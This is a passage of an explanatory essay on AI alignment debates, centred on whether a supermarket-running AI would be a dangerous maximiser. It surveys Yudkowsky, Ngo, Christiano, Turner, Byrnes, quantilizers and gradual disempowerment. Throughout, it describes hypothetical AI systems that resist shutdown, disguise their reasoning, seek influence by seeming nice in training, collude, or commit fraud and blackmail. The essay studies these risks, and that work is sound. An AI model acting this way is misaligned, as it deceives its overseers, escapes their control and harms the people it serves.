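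Christiano agreed that more powerful systems are more likely to want things in Soares's sense, but he expected this to depend mainly on how they earn reward in training, not on how long their tasks are. One commenter replied that it would be clearer to say that capable systems will have wants, and to ask separately whether people will be able to see and control those wants. He thought the outlook would be fairly hopeful if we could keep reading AI systems' honest reasoning, but he worried that training might teach them to disguise it.

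Another comment in the discussion described how an AI might work on a long task without wanting a long-term outcome. The AI has a six-month objective, and every hour a person rates its actions by how well they seem to serve that objective. The AI might end up wanting only to take actions that the person will approve of. But the person may fail to recognise the best actions, and then the AI will either do without them or learn to make poor ones look good.

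Christiano's side of the argument was also stronger in 2023 than it is now. One of its supporters pointed out that much of the goal-seeking in the agents of the time came from instructions and programs that people had written around a model that imitated human text. He said this would no longer be reassuring if most of an agent's ability came from reinforcement learning, which developers now use to train agents on tasks.

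### Why rules might give way

The obvious precaution is to forbid the plans we don't want. Suppose the supermarket AI ranks four ways of ending the drivers' strike by how many millions each would save. The figures are invented.

| Plan | Predicted saving |
|---|---|
| Bribe the union's leader | 9 |
| Pay the leader's brother a large fee as a consultant | 8 |
| Leak the leader's medical records to a newspaper | 7 |
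| Offer the drivers a better deal | 5 |

If the owners ban bribery, the AI hires the brother. If they also ban payments to relatives, it leaks the medical records. It makes the drivers an offer only after the third ban. A real planner would have far more than four options, including some the owners could never have thought of. Yudkowsky has called this the problem of the nearest unblocked strategy. A ban rules out one plan but doesn't change the reasons the AI favours similar ones.

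The owners would do better if the AI's scoring counted corruption and intimidation against a plan, since all three nasty options would then score lower. Ngo proposed something like this when he said that a mind could have obedience as its rough goal just as plausibly as paperclips. He guessed that a large amount of training might make obedience about as strong a constraint as the human survival instinct. People sometimes override that instinct, but he called it "a pretty good starting point". Yudkowsky asked whether he meant as strong as the human instinct to maximise genetic fitness, which hardly anyone has. He said that when you train hard for one thing, you get other things that go along with it.

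Ngo replied that our ancestors couldn't understand the concept of genetic fitness, so it makes sense that evolution didn't make them pursue it directly. A language model can explain what obedience is, and this difference favours Ngo's argument. But an AI could understand obedience and still not care about it.

Ngo also asked whether training could produce a planner that spends 99% of its time on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky thought that 1% would still be lethal in a system capable of designing molecular machines. If a project took 10,000 hours of thought, 1% would be 100 hours, plenty of time to finish a plan for getting rid of the operators. He would be reassured only if the fraction were so small that the system never completed such a thought.

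Ngo also suggested building systems that primarily aim to produce plans with certain properties, which needn't only concern outcomes in the world. In his summary of the suggestion, Shah gave the example of deference to a human user. A supermarket AI might look for a plan that its owners would understand and endorse, even if that plan made less profit. Steven Byrnes has a more developed proposal along these lines. Shah doesn't think such approaches solve the problem, but he thinks they raise the level of intelligence at which it becomes fatal. That might leave enough time to use AI to make the world safer.

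Yudkowsky doesn't deny that people could build such a system. In Shah's summary, he answers that these properties tend to weaken the planning, and that the first very capable systems probably won't have them. To explain why, Soares compared a plan to a laser that has to hit a distant target, refocusing when it meets fog and changing direction when it meets a mirror. Switching an AI off or giving it a new aim disturbs its plan in a similar way, and we want the plan to correct for every disturbance except these.

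According to Yudkowsky, people at a workshop spent several days trying to describe a system that would let them shut it down without steering them into doing so, and every proposal failed. In one type of failure, an AI plans as though nobody will ever press its off switch, so when it designs an improved version of itself, it has no reason to include one.

He also doubts that a rule would survive a large increase in intelligence. You might be able to build a weak AI that believes 2 + 2 = 5, he says, but he suspects it would start to act as though the answer were 4 if you made it much smarter. Similarly, an AI that studied its own decisions might notice that a rule keeps losing it money and try to drop it. The comparison works if the AI regards the rule as a mistake in its pursuit of profit. But an AI that cares about honesty as well as profit has no mistake to correct, and it might even use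 its new intelligence to become more honest.

Ngo pointed out that people's goals and moral constraints vary greatly with the culture they grow up in, so an AI slightly above human level might also differ greatly from Yudkowsky's model. Yudkowsky thinks that people as capable as Einstein or John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped develop utility theory, already begin to fit his model more closely. This is weak evidence because it rests on his impressions of a few exceptional people, none of whom tried to take over the world.

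### What Yudkowsky does not claim

Yudkowsky's argument does not require an AI to contain an explicit utility function. He says humans hold only "fragments of consequentialism", and that our actions work to the extent that those fragments fit together. He thinks mathematical results about coherent choice show what the fragments resemble when they fit together well, but he sees explicit reflection on utility functions as a possible late stage of the process. In his view, training on hard tasks teaches a system to stop undoing its own work long before that stage.

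Yudkowsky is pessimistic because he believes people won't find the right methods in time, but he doesn't say that safe and capable AI is impossible. He repeatedly objected when Ngo replaced "by default" with "necessarily" in summarising his views, and told him that "very very little is universally necessary". He said that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, we could even build a superintelligence that thought 2 + 2 = 5.

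Ngo's broadest criticism was that Yudkowsky trusts a single abstraction too much. In a 2008 debate, Yudkowsky emphasised AI that improves itself, but AI later became much more capable without improving itself. He conceded that he might have missed something, but later said that consequentialism was a significantly simpler idea than self-improvement.

Ngo still wanted to see Yudkowsky's idea of consequentialism lead to a surprising prediction that came true, because that would help him tell a precise concept from an evocative metaphor. Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong test because he saw the idea as more like probability theory or calculus than like Newton's theory of gravity, and people don't expect calculus to predict a new planet. But it is much harder to check whether consequentialism fits an AI system that doesn't exist yet than to check whether calculus fits a planet's motion.

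It is also unclear how much of the argument applies to a supermarket. Yudkowsky mostly had in mind what he calls a pivotal act, which would stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. He thinks this would take abilities noticeably beyond any human's. Human managers already run supermarkets at a profit with only fragments of consequentialism, so an AI presumably could too. His argument is stronger if owners keep asking for better results than any person could achieve.

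Even then, something has to determine which outcome the AI steers towards. Shah agrees that plans with a very large effect on the world require consequentialist reasoning, and that people will build systems capable of it. But he thinks this reasoning is frightening only if aimed at a bad goal, and he sees a real chance that it will be aimed at a good enough one without much special effort. Soares accepts that the mathematics doesn't determine which outcome an AI will pursue. Given a plan clever enough to force history down a narrow path, he would be fairly confident that it worked like a laser, but "not at all confident" about where it was pointing.

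## The case for schemas: acting professionally without maximising professionalism

People who value honesty answer questions truthfully, and most of the lies they could tell never occur to them. They don't usually search for the most honest thing they could do. Violet Hour suggests that an advanced AI could think in much the same way. "We don't argmax(virtue)", Violet Hour writes, because the virtue schema governs how we search for plans as well as how we judge them. It can affect which plans come to mind and when we stop looking.

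Suppose the owners of the supermarket chain want an AI that acts like a good business professional. The AI might have learned a schema for how such people think and behave, and think and behave that way itself. Or it might have learned a function that rates plans by how professional they seem, and look for the plan with the highest rating, even if no human would call that plan professional. Violet Hour argues that an AI could run Walmart by acting on the schema, without searching for the highest-rated plan.

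Violet Hour accepts that agents face some pressure to become more coherent as they get more capable. But this pressure need not push them towards dangerous maximising, and Violet Hour has not seen an argument that it would.

We might expect an AI to have human-like schemas because language models learn from human writing, which is full of plans and judgements about plans. A commenter objected that these models learn to predict the next word, which people do much worse than even GPT-3, so their internal machinery is probably very different from ours. He added that human intelligence and human values seem to depend on largely separate machinery, so an AI could copy the first without the second. Violet Hour replied that planning involves both, because choosing a plan requires predicting its results and deciding whether they are worth having. An AI that learned to plan from people would therefore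 probably pick up some of their values too. This reply is good for an AI that learns to plan mainly from human text, but weaker for one that learns mainly by trial and error.

### Why the highest-scoring plan can be the worst

Suppose the chain's bank is deciding whether to renew a large loan, and the AI needs a plan to persuade it. The AI has a scorer that rates plans and a schema that makes it much more likely to think of some plans than others. The figures are invented.

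| Plan | Score | True quality | Chance that the schema proposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut costs and show the bank a new budget | 0.80 | 0.78 | 50% |
| Sell a warehouse to reduce the debt | 0.75 | 0.76 | 30% |
| Bring in a new investor | 0.70 | 0.72 | 19.9% |
| Hide unpaid bills from the bank | 0.97 | −5 | 0.1% |

The scorer is very accurate about the three ordinary plans, but it badly overrates the fraud because it learned from cases in which healthy-looking accounts belonged to healthy businesses. An AI that picks the highest-scoring of the four plans will therefore hide the bills.

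An AI that acts on the first plan its schema proposes does much better. Its expected quality is

0.5 × 0.78 + 0.3 × 0.76 + 0.199 × 0.72 + 0.001 × (−5) ≈ 0.76.

But a sensible planner usually compares several plans. Suppose the AI draws n proposals from its schema and keeps the highest-scoring one. It then chooses the fraud if the fraud comes up even once, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

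| Proposals compared | Chance that the fraud wins | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.76 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.72 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −2.87 |

Comparing two proposals raises the expected quality of the AI's choice from 0.756 to 0.762. But by the fourth proposal the expected quality has fallen below 0.756, and it keeps falling as the AI compares more.

Making the fraud less likely to come to mind only delays the problem. If the AI proposed it once in 10,000 times instead of once in 1,000, it would reach the same 63% chance of considering it after 10,000 proposals, which a fast computer could get through very quickly. So the schema must limit the search as well as supply the AI's starting ideas. Perhaps it could end the search once a decent plan turns up, or rule out dishonest plans however well they score.

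Statisticians call the underlying problem the optimiser's curse. If you choose the highest-rated of many options, its rating will tend to be too high, and the more options you consider, the worse this gets.

Commenters on Grace's 2022 essay argued about a similar problem with pictures of faces. Soares accepted that AI can learn what a face is, but said that if you ask for the most face-like image possible, the result doesn't look very human. Another commenter replied that people don't use image generators this way. If you ask a generator for its most typical face, you get a normal one, and he posted an example. A third commenter thought this missed the point, because someone who wants a really good essay doesn't want the most typical essay. Similarly, the owners of a supermarket chain may want a really good business plan rather than the most typical one.

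### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher, proposed a formal alternative to argmax called a quantilizer, which fixes the strength of the search in advance. It starts with a base distribution, which gives the probability that some trusted source would choose each plan. In our example, the trusted source could be the schema. The quantilizer ranks the plans by score, keeps the top-scoring plans that together make up a fraction q of the probability, and picks at random from those. It behaves exactly like the trusted source when q is 1, and more like a maximiser as q approaches zero.

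For the loan, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 keeps the fraud, which has probability 0.001, and fills the other 0.499 with cost-cutting. It chooses the fraud 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2% of the time, and its expected quality is about 0.77, slightly better than the AI can achieve by comparing any number of proposals. With q = 0.1, the chance of fraud rises to 1% and the expected quality falls to 0.72, both close to the results of comparing ten proposals.

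A quantilizer's main attraction is that its designers don't need to know which plans are bad. If the trusted source would choose a plan with probability p, the quantilizer chooses it with probability at most p/q. So on average it does at most 1/q times as much harm as the source would.

That guarantee depends on the quality of the base distribution. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, asked what that distribution should be and where to set the cut-off. He doubted that any cut-off would leave mostly good plans if every possible plan were equally likely. A schema learned from competent people is a much better starting point, but the quantilizer would still multiply any bad habits in the schema.

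### Values that guide the search

Turner prefers to avoid designs in which an AI's only aim is a high score. He describes a value as a large collection of learned influences on decisions. For example, a person who loves sweets has thousands of small habits of noticing, wanting and planning for them, and would still love sweets if some of these habits were removed. Turner doesn't think there is a number in the person's head that they try to maximise.

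He illustrates the difference with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. Suppose she makes him care only about what she would rate as working hard. At first he studies, because that earns a good rating. But she has a crush on the gym teacher, so her ratings go up slightly when her son spends time near him, and the boy learns to spend more time there. If the boy became vastly more intelligent, he might find a strange pattern of scribbles on a blackboard that would make her rate his behaviour at ten million instead of the usual eight or nine.

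Now suppose she makes him care about hard work itself. He still has to judge which plans involve working hard, and he sometimes gets this wrong. But he has no reason to look for a plan that fools his own judgement, because if it succeeded he would do less work. Turner argues that any agent able to think about its own thinking would avoid deceiving itself in this way, whatever it valued.

An AI with this kind of concern for honest dealing might handle the loan differently. It could predict that searching thousands of ideas for the one its scorer rates highest would probably turn up a trick, and choose not to do it. Turner accepts that such an agent would still make ordinary mistakes, just as he might pass over a good research project because he was in a bad mood. But these mistakes would be accidents, and he doesn't expect them to be catastrophic.

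Byrnes replied that Turner had moved the problem rather than solved it. Suppose a programmer wants an AI to make diamonds, but the AI's idea of a diamond differs slightly from the programmer's. The AI may find what it considers a brilliant way to make lots of diamonds, while the programmer thinks it is exploiting a loophole. In Byrnes's view, Turner's agent seems free of conflict only because his account leaves out the person who wanted the diamonds. Another critic said that an AI with badly wrong values wouldn't bother to manipulate anyone's ratings, but would fight us for resources instead.

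Turner's argument gives a good reason why an AI with the right schema might not corrupt it by thinking harder, but it doesn't show that training will produce the right schema. A supermarket AI could sincerely believe that a good professional keeps bad news from the board, and taking care not to fool itself wouldn't correct that belief.

### Caring how a result comes about

Yudkowsky's cases mostly involve an AI that pursues some outcome and gets around whatever rules people set. Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, suggests also giving the AI preferences about how it reaches that outcome. His example AI rates every plan on whether it will lead to lots of paperclips and on how well it fits the idea that "the humans will remain in control". It then combines the two ratings and picks a plan that does well on both.

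A ranking of final outcomes can't express the idea of owners remaining in control. Suppose a supermarket AI locks its owners out in January and lets them back in at Christmas. An AI that cared only about whether the owners were in control at the end of the year would be satisfied, but the plan fits the idea of them remaining in control very badly. Byrnes adds that an AI that cared about the owners remaining in control wouldn't deliberately rewrite itself to stop caring, because it would also rate that plan terribly, though it might still do so by accident.

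Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky that powerful AI systems will have preferences about the distant future, and criticises people who think we could build one without such preferences. Unlike Yudkowsky, Byrnes thinks a powerful AI could also care about other things. He points out that humans care about both and have still invented rocket engines.

His sketch leaves a lot open, including how the AI should combine its two ratings. If it averages them, a large enough pile of paperclips could make up for any loss of human control. The Gradient's *After Orthogonality*, an essay about virtue and AI, suggests a rule that avoids this kind of trade. Its slogan is "promote x x-ingly", so an agent that values honesty should promote honesty by honest means. The agent rates each possible act on how honest it is now and on how much honesty it expects the act to lead to in its own later acts. Both ratings are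 capped, and the cap on future honesty is lower.

For example, suppose an act can score up to 10 points for being honest now and up to 3 for the honesty it leads to later. The AI might give a slightly evasive answer that loses 1 point now and gains 2 later. But it would never commit a fraud that loses 8 points now, because it could gain at most 3 later.

The Gradient adds that the rule is practical only if acting honestly is usually a good way to promote honesty. In a supermarket, this seems plausible when fair dealing earns the trust of suppliers, who then deal fairly in return, but less plausible when nobody can tell a fair buyer from a cheat.

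Someone might object that these agents are maximisers, because Byrnes's AI looks for a high combined rating and The Gradient states its rule as a sum of two utility functions. Shah points out that any behaviour maximises some utility function, which suggests that we could call every schema a maximiser too.

However, even if we call every agent a maximiser, some become more dangerous than others when they have more time to think. In the loan example, an AI that keeps searching for a higher score becomes more likely to commit fraud the longer it searches, while an AI that acts on its schema's first proposal commits fraud 0.1% of the time, however long it has.

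The objection does expose a weakness in Byrnes's sketch. His AI still compares many plans by their ratings, and its idea of human control could be wrong in the same way as the scorer in the loan example. Byrnes calls this a hard, open question. He suggests the AI could notice when the associations that make up a concept no longer fit together, and lower the plan's rating or ask a person. One commenter replied that the proposal was too abstract to test. He wanted Byrnes to build a toy world and write "the human remains in control" as a mathematical function, and noted that researchers at Yudkowsky's institute had worked on the problem much more concretely without solving it.

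### Learning a role from people

The political scientists James March and Johan Olsen describe a similar way of making decisions in humans, which they call the logic of appropriateness. People following it ask what sort of situation they are in, what their role is, and what someone in that role should do. March and Olsen contrast this with a logic of consequences, in which people choose the action with the best expected results. For example, an auditor who finds money missing from the accounts reports it because that is an auditor's job, without needing to work out whether reporting it will lead to the best possible outcome.

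*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) applies this kind of thinking to AI. In its model, people decide what to do by completing patterns, somewhat as a language model continues a text. What counts as appropriate, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation, depends on the context and often can't be written down as a rule.

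Leibo and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that has to throw away sweet wrappers but keep a lost phone. In 2016, safety researchers considered this difficult because they assumed a designer would have to write a reward function covering everything people want from a cleaner. A language model can already infer that a phone probably belongs to someone, and Leibo and colleagues say you can simply tell it to behave as a human janitor would. When such a system fails, they say, it tends to look as if it has lost track of its role, for example when a user tricks it into ignoring its safety rules.

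This supports Violet Hour's view that a short description of a role can convey a great deal of unstated common sense. But Leibo and colleagues relied on the fact that the most powerful systems of 2024 had learned by imitating people. They accept that reinforcement learning seemed likely to produce agents with alien aims, so the argument is less reassuring about agents trained that way than about the chatbots of 2024.

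Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that developers should train an AI to meet the standards that suit its role, instead of treating its task as satisfying people's preferences. They think existing methods already do this to some extent. When people rate a chatbot's answers, they usually judge whether each answer is helpful or truthful, rather than whether they personally enjoy it.

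For a general assistant, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose the standard of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume that it knows what you want, and doesn't pretend that a hard choice has one best answer. If you are angry and want to hurt someone, it might try to dissuade you, and it might refuse to do the harm itself. They also want everyone with a stake in an AI's behaviour to have a say in its standards. For a supermarket, this would include the suppliers, staff and shoppers as well as the owners. (AI companies already write standards of professional conduct for their own models.)

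Including outsiders is important because an AI could serve its clients perfectly and still do terrible harm to everyone else. An essay in The Gradient describes a marriage therapist AI on Mars that cares for one couple extremely well, but strips the Earth for computing power to become an even better therapist. The essay proposes that AI systems carry general virtues such as kindness and honesty into every role. The phrase "good business professional" already implies some of this, since we wouldn't normally apply it to a manager who made money by poisoning customers.

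### Unfamiliar situations and dishonest professionals

A schema learned from human managers may offer little guidance in situations that no human manager has faced. Suppose the supermarket AI and its rivals' AI systems can see each other's prices as soon as they change. Each system learns that its rivals will match a price cut within a second, so none of them cuts prices, and shoppers pay more. A manager knows that she mustn't phone a competitor to fix prices. Here no one has contacted a competitor, so the AI may have no clear professional habit to follow.

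Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think imitating human judgement may be enough for most everyday situations. For questions far from past human experience, they suspect an AI will need to reason reliably through many steps about what it ought to do. They suggest combining machine learning with formal systems such as deontic logic, a logic for working out what follows from a set of duties. That might help the AI check a long argument about price matching, but people would still have to decide which duties it starts from.

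A maximiser would have this problem too, and probably worse. Its scorer also learned from familiar cases, and the maximiser searches for high-scoring plans, including strange ones where the scorer is least reliable. An AI acting on a schema mostly meets strange situations only when outside events create them, and it can then stop and ask its owners. But this protection shrinks as AI systems transform the economy, because strange situations will then arise much more often.

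Human professionals sometimes commit fraud, and an AI that learns from them may learn to do the same. In the loan example, the schema proposes fraud only once in a thousand times. But if the AI makes 1,000 separate decisions like this one and always acts on its first proposal, it has a 63% chance of committing fraud at least once. An AI running 300 shops might make that many decisions in a morning. Copies of the same model in different companies could also share a tendency to commit fraud, whereas human fraudsters have to learn it separately.

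This objection need not defeat Violet Hour's argument, which is about extinction. The police can deal with an AI-run supermarket chain that occasionally commits fraud, and supermarkets run by humans have the same problem. The objection is more serious if we want to trust such systems with decisions where a single failure could be catastrophic.

Leibo and colleagues stress that social norms depend on other people's approval and disapproval. A manager who thinks about hiding bills can imagine how her colleagues would react. An AI might have learned her usual honesty without being under the same pressure, especially if other AI systems have replaced her colleagues. Leibo and colleagues also warn that a shared sense of what is appropriate can keep bad behaviour going. If everyone in a trade pads their invoices, an AI that learns the trade's normal conduct will pad them too.

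Some fraud happens because people care too much about an outcome and too little about their role. The Gradient cites the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright's *On Fraud* for the claim that scientists who cared only about spreading the truth would predictably resort to fraud, bribery and propaganda to promote what they believed. Science works better when researchers try to persuade one another by doing good research. If Bright is right, an AI given a stronger desire for good results could be less honest than one given a stronger sense of its job.

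### Hard problems and the search they require

The hardest objection for Violet Hour is that AI may owe its competence to the same search that the schema is supposed to restrain. A commenter in one online discussion imagined asking an AI for a plan to beat a chess grandmaster. The AI tells you to ask him how his trip to Madrid went. He realises that you know about his affair, and deliberately loses. This plan is more reliable than playing good chess because it works whatever moves he makes.

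Chess programs search an enormous number of positions, but they consider only moves on the board, so they beat every grandmaster without resorting to actions such as blackmail. This suggests that a role can make an AI safer by limiting the kinds of action it considers, even if it searches very hard among them. The Gradient makes a similar argument about mathematics. Among mathematical actions, doing excellent work is usually also the best way to bring about more of it, so a mathematician can pursue excellence without doing harm.

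The difficulty is that most jobs, unlike board games, have no clear limits on which actions belong to them. An essay in The Gradient asks whether a mathematician is still doing mathematics when she takes the bus to her office, or when she buys amphetamines to help her concentrate. It asks the same about an AI mathematician that searches for new papers or harvests the Earth for computing power. According to the essay, these questions have answers, but complicated ones. Business is harder still, because lobbying, lawsuits and advertising are normal parts of running a large company. An AI could do a lot of damage while considering only actions that chief executives have taken before.

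The AI may also have nobody to imitate in some tasks. One of Turner's critics argued that where an AI can't copy existing behaviour or learn by playing against itself, it has to make plans and choose among them with a learned scorer. Over-optimisation does the most harm in that situation. Byrnes admits that an AI with only one goal will achieve it more effectively than an AI that also cares about human control. He sees this as a fact about the world rather than a flaw in his design, but an owner comparing profits might not care about the difference.

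The loan example can show how serious the problem is. Suppose there is also a brilliant, honest plan with a score of 0.95, which the schema proposes exactly as often as the fraud, once in 1,000 times. Only the fraud scores higher. The AI needs to consider many proposals to have a good chance of finding the brilliant plan, but each one could also be the fraud. After n proposals, the chance that it has found the brilliant plan and hasn't found the fraud is

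0.999ⁿ − 0.998ⁿ.

This peaks at only 25%, at around 700 proposals. If the AI searches less, it will probably miss the brilliant plan, and if it searches more, it will probably commit fraud.

The odds are much better if the schema makes the AI less likely to think of the fraud than of the brilliant honest plan. If the fraud comes up once in 10,000 proposals and the brilliant plan still comes up once in 1,000, the best chance of getting the plan without the fraud rises to about 72%, at roughly 2,400 proposals. So a schema could leave an AI free to solve hard problems, but only if training makes good unusual ideas much more common than ideas that merely fool the scorer.

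## The case that AI need not be a maximiser to be dangerous

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, argued in a reply to Violet Hour's argument that the AI running the supermarket chain could be dangerous even if training succeeds and it never searches for the highest-scoring plan. He pointed out that humans aren't dangerous maximisers either, yet we have killed off many species, and human groups have destroyed one another through war and genocide. He also blamed us for the end of the Neanderthals, though scientists still debate how they died out. Grace's story of AI systems running shops and campaigns sounded plausible to him, but he doubted that everything would turn out all right for humans.

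### Clever octopuses

Kokotajlo agreed with Violet Hour that AI systems will have fairly human-like concepts, at least compared with other possible minds, but he still expected their values to be alien. As an analogy, he imagined people breeding octopuses for intelligence, rewarding and selecting the ones that were best at predicting internet text and later at writing it. These octopuses would be much more like us than wild ones are, but he thought it would be frightening if they became smarter than humans while people came to trust them and gave them work in important systems.

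Violet Hour shared the worry about the octopuses, but expected both them and AI systems to inherit some human ways of weighing plans, and so saw a "small-but-non-negligible" chance of extinction or worse. If Grace's story did go wrong, Violet Hour thought the most likely cause would be dangerous maximisers, or AI systems that greedily sought influence. Violet Hour accepted that extinction doesn't require maximisers, but thought they were the most plausible route to it, rather than to "something else weird and potentially not great". Kokotajlo put the chance of disaster much higher, though below 99%. He wrote that "humans instrumentally converge all the time", pointed to human groups' constant struggles for power, and asked why octopuses or AI systems wouldn't do the same.

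Human history proves that a species can do enormous harm without having a utility function, but it is weaker evidence that AI will do the same. People have mostly wiped out animals because they wanted meat or land and cared too little about the animals. To do similar harm, an AI would also have to want something that conflicted with our needs and care too little about us.

Violet Hour's post cites a reason, from Paul Christiano, to expect AI to care at least a little about humans. A very powerful civilisation could keep humans alive with a tiny share of its resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and most human societies would spend a far larger share than that on any number of different goals. A maximiser with no interest in people would not spend even a trillionth on us, but an agent with a mixture of concerns might. So Kokotajlo's comparison with humans makes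 serious harm easier to imagine and complete extinction somewhat harder. This is only limited reassurance, because plenty of people have cared about species that died out anyway.

### Hard objectives and new routes

Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein (2022) made a more careful argument in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*. They count a system as goal-directed if it fairly reliably brings about some objective, and their definition doesn't use utility functions. An AI that only gives advice also counts if we consider it together with the people who follow the advice.

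Jenner and Treutlein agree with Grace that an AI could drive a car from one place to another without being dangerous. But they say people will also want much harder things, such as preventing all diseases. A system that reliably does something all of humanity currently can't must, almost by definition, find new and strange ways to do it. They argue that most of these ways include steps like acquiring resources or manipulating people. They expect people will eventually give AI systems objectives that are harder to achieve than taking control from humanity.

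Competition can make an ordinary objective hard to achieve. Suppose a political party has an AI that places advertisements well enough to win elections but is nowhere near capable of taking over the world. Once the other party has an equally good AI, the first party needs one that can beat it, which is harder, and the other party will soon need something better still.

New routes to an objective aren't always dangerous. A party wins an election by influencing voters, so a new way to win will usually be a new way to influence people. But there may be a better delivery timetable for a supermarket's 300 shops than any human has found, and it would only move lorries around. The danger depends on how much of the objective involves other people, and running a business involves shoppers, suppliers, staff and regulators every day.

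Even if most of the effective routes are dangerous, the AI may not be likely to take one. Suppose 90% of the routes to some objective involve manipulation, but training has made the AI 50 times as likely to think of any given honest route as of any given manipulative one. The manipulative share of its ideas is then

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 50) ≈ 15%.

Rivalry can make this worse. Competitors copy the honest ideas that work, and those ideas stop giving anyone an advantage. If honest routes fall to 1% of the ones that still win, the manipulative share of the AI's winning ideas rises to

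0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.01 × 50) ≈ 66%.

Violet Hour doubted Jenner and Treutlein's argument for a different reason. Objectives may not fall on a single scale of difficulty, so an AI could be superhuman at some broad tasks without being able to do every supposedly easier task. For example, a system that outsells every rival might be very bad at overthrowing a government.

Jenner and Treutlein accept that it should be possible to build AI that reaches hard objectives safely, but say that nobody yet knows how. They also accept Grace's point that people mostly won't build systems they know to be disastrous. People might still build one unknowingly, either because the world gets worse too slowly for anyone to notice, or because safety methods work up to some level of ability and then suddenly fail.

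One reader objected that humanity will get better at controlling AI, partly by using some AI systems to keep others in check. Soldiers are far more powerful with modern weapons than they were with swords and shields, but no single soldier can take over even a small city. A coup requires many soldiers to trust one another, and many coups fail because they don't. So the reader thought the danger depended largely on whether AI systems would collude.

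Defenders of the post replied that AI systems could appear to keep to the law while people, who still owned the economy on paper, found it harder and harder to get what they wanted from it.

### Christiano's two kinds of failure

That picture comes from *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), which describes two ways humanity could lose control without a sudden attack by one powerful AI.

The first begins with the difference between goals we can easily measure and goals we can't. If you want Bob to vote for Alice, you can try different ways of persuading him and see which work. But if you want to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, you can't rely on trial and error, and you have to understand why your help would lead to a good outcome. Christiano expects machine learning to make us much better at pursuing measurable goals, and so to widen the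 gap between how well we pursue the two kinds of goal.

In Christiano's story, profit is the measure of the value companies deliver to consumers, and companies eventually earn it mostly by manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Police forces in the story reduce complaints by suppressing them and hiding their own failures. Investors try to do some good with their profits, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded.

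For a while, people correct the measures themselves. If a supermarket AI raises its satisfaction scores by surveying only happy customers, the owners can choose whom to survey. But the economy eventually becomes too complicated for people to correct the measures unaided, so they use AI for that too, and judge its work by further measures. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because people do get richer for a time and the early stages look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. A country that slows down also falls behind the others.

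Christiano's second kind of failure involves systems that seek influence for themselves. His examples of influence-seekers are organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. Machine learning searches a vast number of behaviours and keeps those that do well by some standard. An AI that wants influence has a good reason to do well in training, because AIs that do well get used. If developers favour systems that seem nice, the best way for such an AI to gain influence is to seem nice.

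Christiano said he didn't know how often training would produce AIs that seek influence. Many goals could lead an AI to do so, and only a narrow range would match what its developers intended. But training changes successful systems gradually, so an AI might already be trying to do roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough for seeking influence to help its score.

Influence-seeking systems would behave well as long as it served them. Their incentives would change once people depended on AI too heavily to recover from many systems failing at once. Christiano thought such a failure would probably happen during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, with each failure setting off more. It could also happen quietly, with military leaders giving an order and finding that nobody carries it out.

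The researcher Carl Shulman complained in a comment that Christiano's wording led readers to think his scenarios didn't involve robot armies. Shulman argued that any effective army would be robotic by then, so AI systems in conflict with people would have military force that people couldn't overcome.

Neither kind of failure quite fits Grace's Walmart system. A good business professional doesn't extort people, even if it would raise profits, and an AI that secretly wants influence is only pretending to be a good business professional.

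### How good managers could leave people without influence

Later writers have argued that people could lose control even if each AI did its job more or less as its owners wished. For example, in a 2021 story by the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, companies automate their management to keep up with competitors and eventually trade mostly with one another, forming what he calls a production web. Nobody can stop the web, and it gradually uses up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

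In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue more generally that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work and participation. As AI replaces that work, institutions have less reason to serve us, and votes and property rights may not make up for the loss.

Suppose the supermarket's AI manager is honest, obeys the law and would step down if the owners told it to. Its suppliers, bank and rivals have AI managers that are just as good. At first, the directors read every important contract. But suppliers give better prices to buyers who answer within a minute, so the directors agree to read monthly summaries instead. The chain then replaces its buyers, accountants and most of its shop staff, because its rivals are doing the same. Few employees are left to go on strike or tell a journalist what they have seen at work.

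The government now collects most of its tax from companies rather than from wages, and gives more weight to what companies want. A farmer's AI adviser truthfully reports that a data centre will pay 5,000 a hectare for land that earns 1,000 growing wheat. The farmer sells, and so do the neighbours. Bread gets more expensive at a time when many of the people who buy it have lost their wages.

If the directors dislike this, they can tell their manager to hire people again and wait for approval before signing anything. It will obey, and the chain will lose customers to rivals that didn't do the same. A speaker in SayIt's *2025 10 20 conversation with plex* (2025) predicted that large agents that reduce human input to their decisions would win, because humans would be "just an unnecessary appendage". The strength of this pressure would depend on how real markets work, which we can't learn from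 the story.

Reversing the process could also get harder with time. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described people building a collective system much more powerful than themselves and eventually being unable to undo the changes, because almost everyone doing anything in the world would be an AI that didn't want them undone. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he said the most likely dangerous future was one in which very few humans understood the most important domains.

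One gap in the story of the good managers is that, if they really serve their owners, the owners can ask them for help. An AI that can run a supermarket chain could presumably also help draft a law to protect farmland, explain it to voters and negotiate with other countries that had the same problem. But a manager with a narrow schema for its job might never raise the subject, since warning the public about the economy isn't part of running shops, and shareholders who were still getting richer might not ask.

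The reader who compared AI systems with soldiers also doubted that this future would be worse than the present. People already deal with companies and states that are cleverer than they are, and although they sometimes lose out, they are much better off than they were in the Stone Age. The reply was that pursuing profit and other measures harder might keep improving our lives for a while and then start to damage them.

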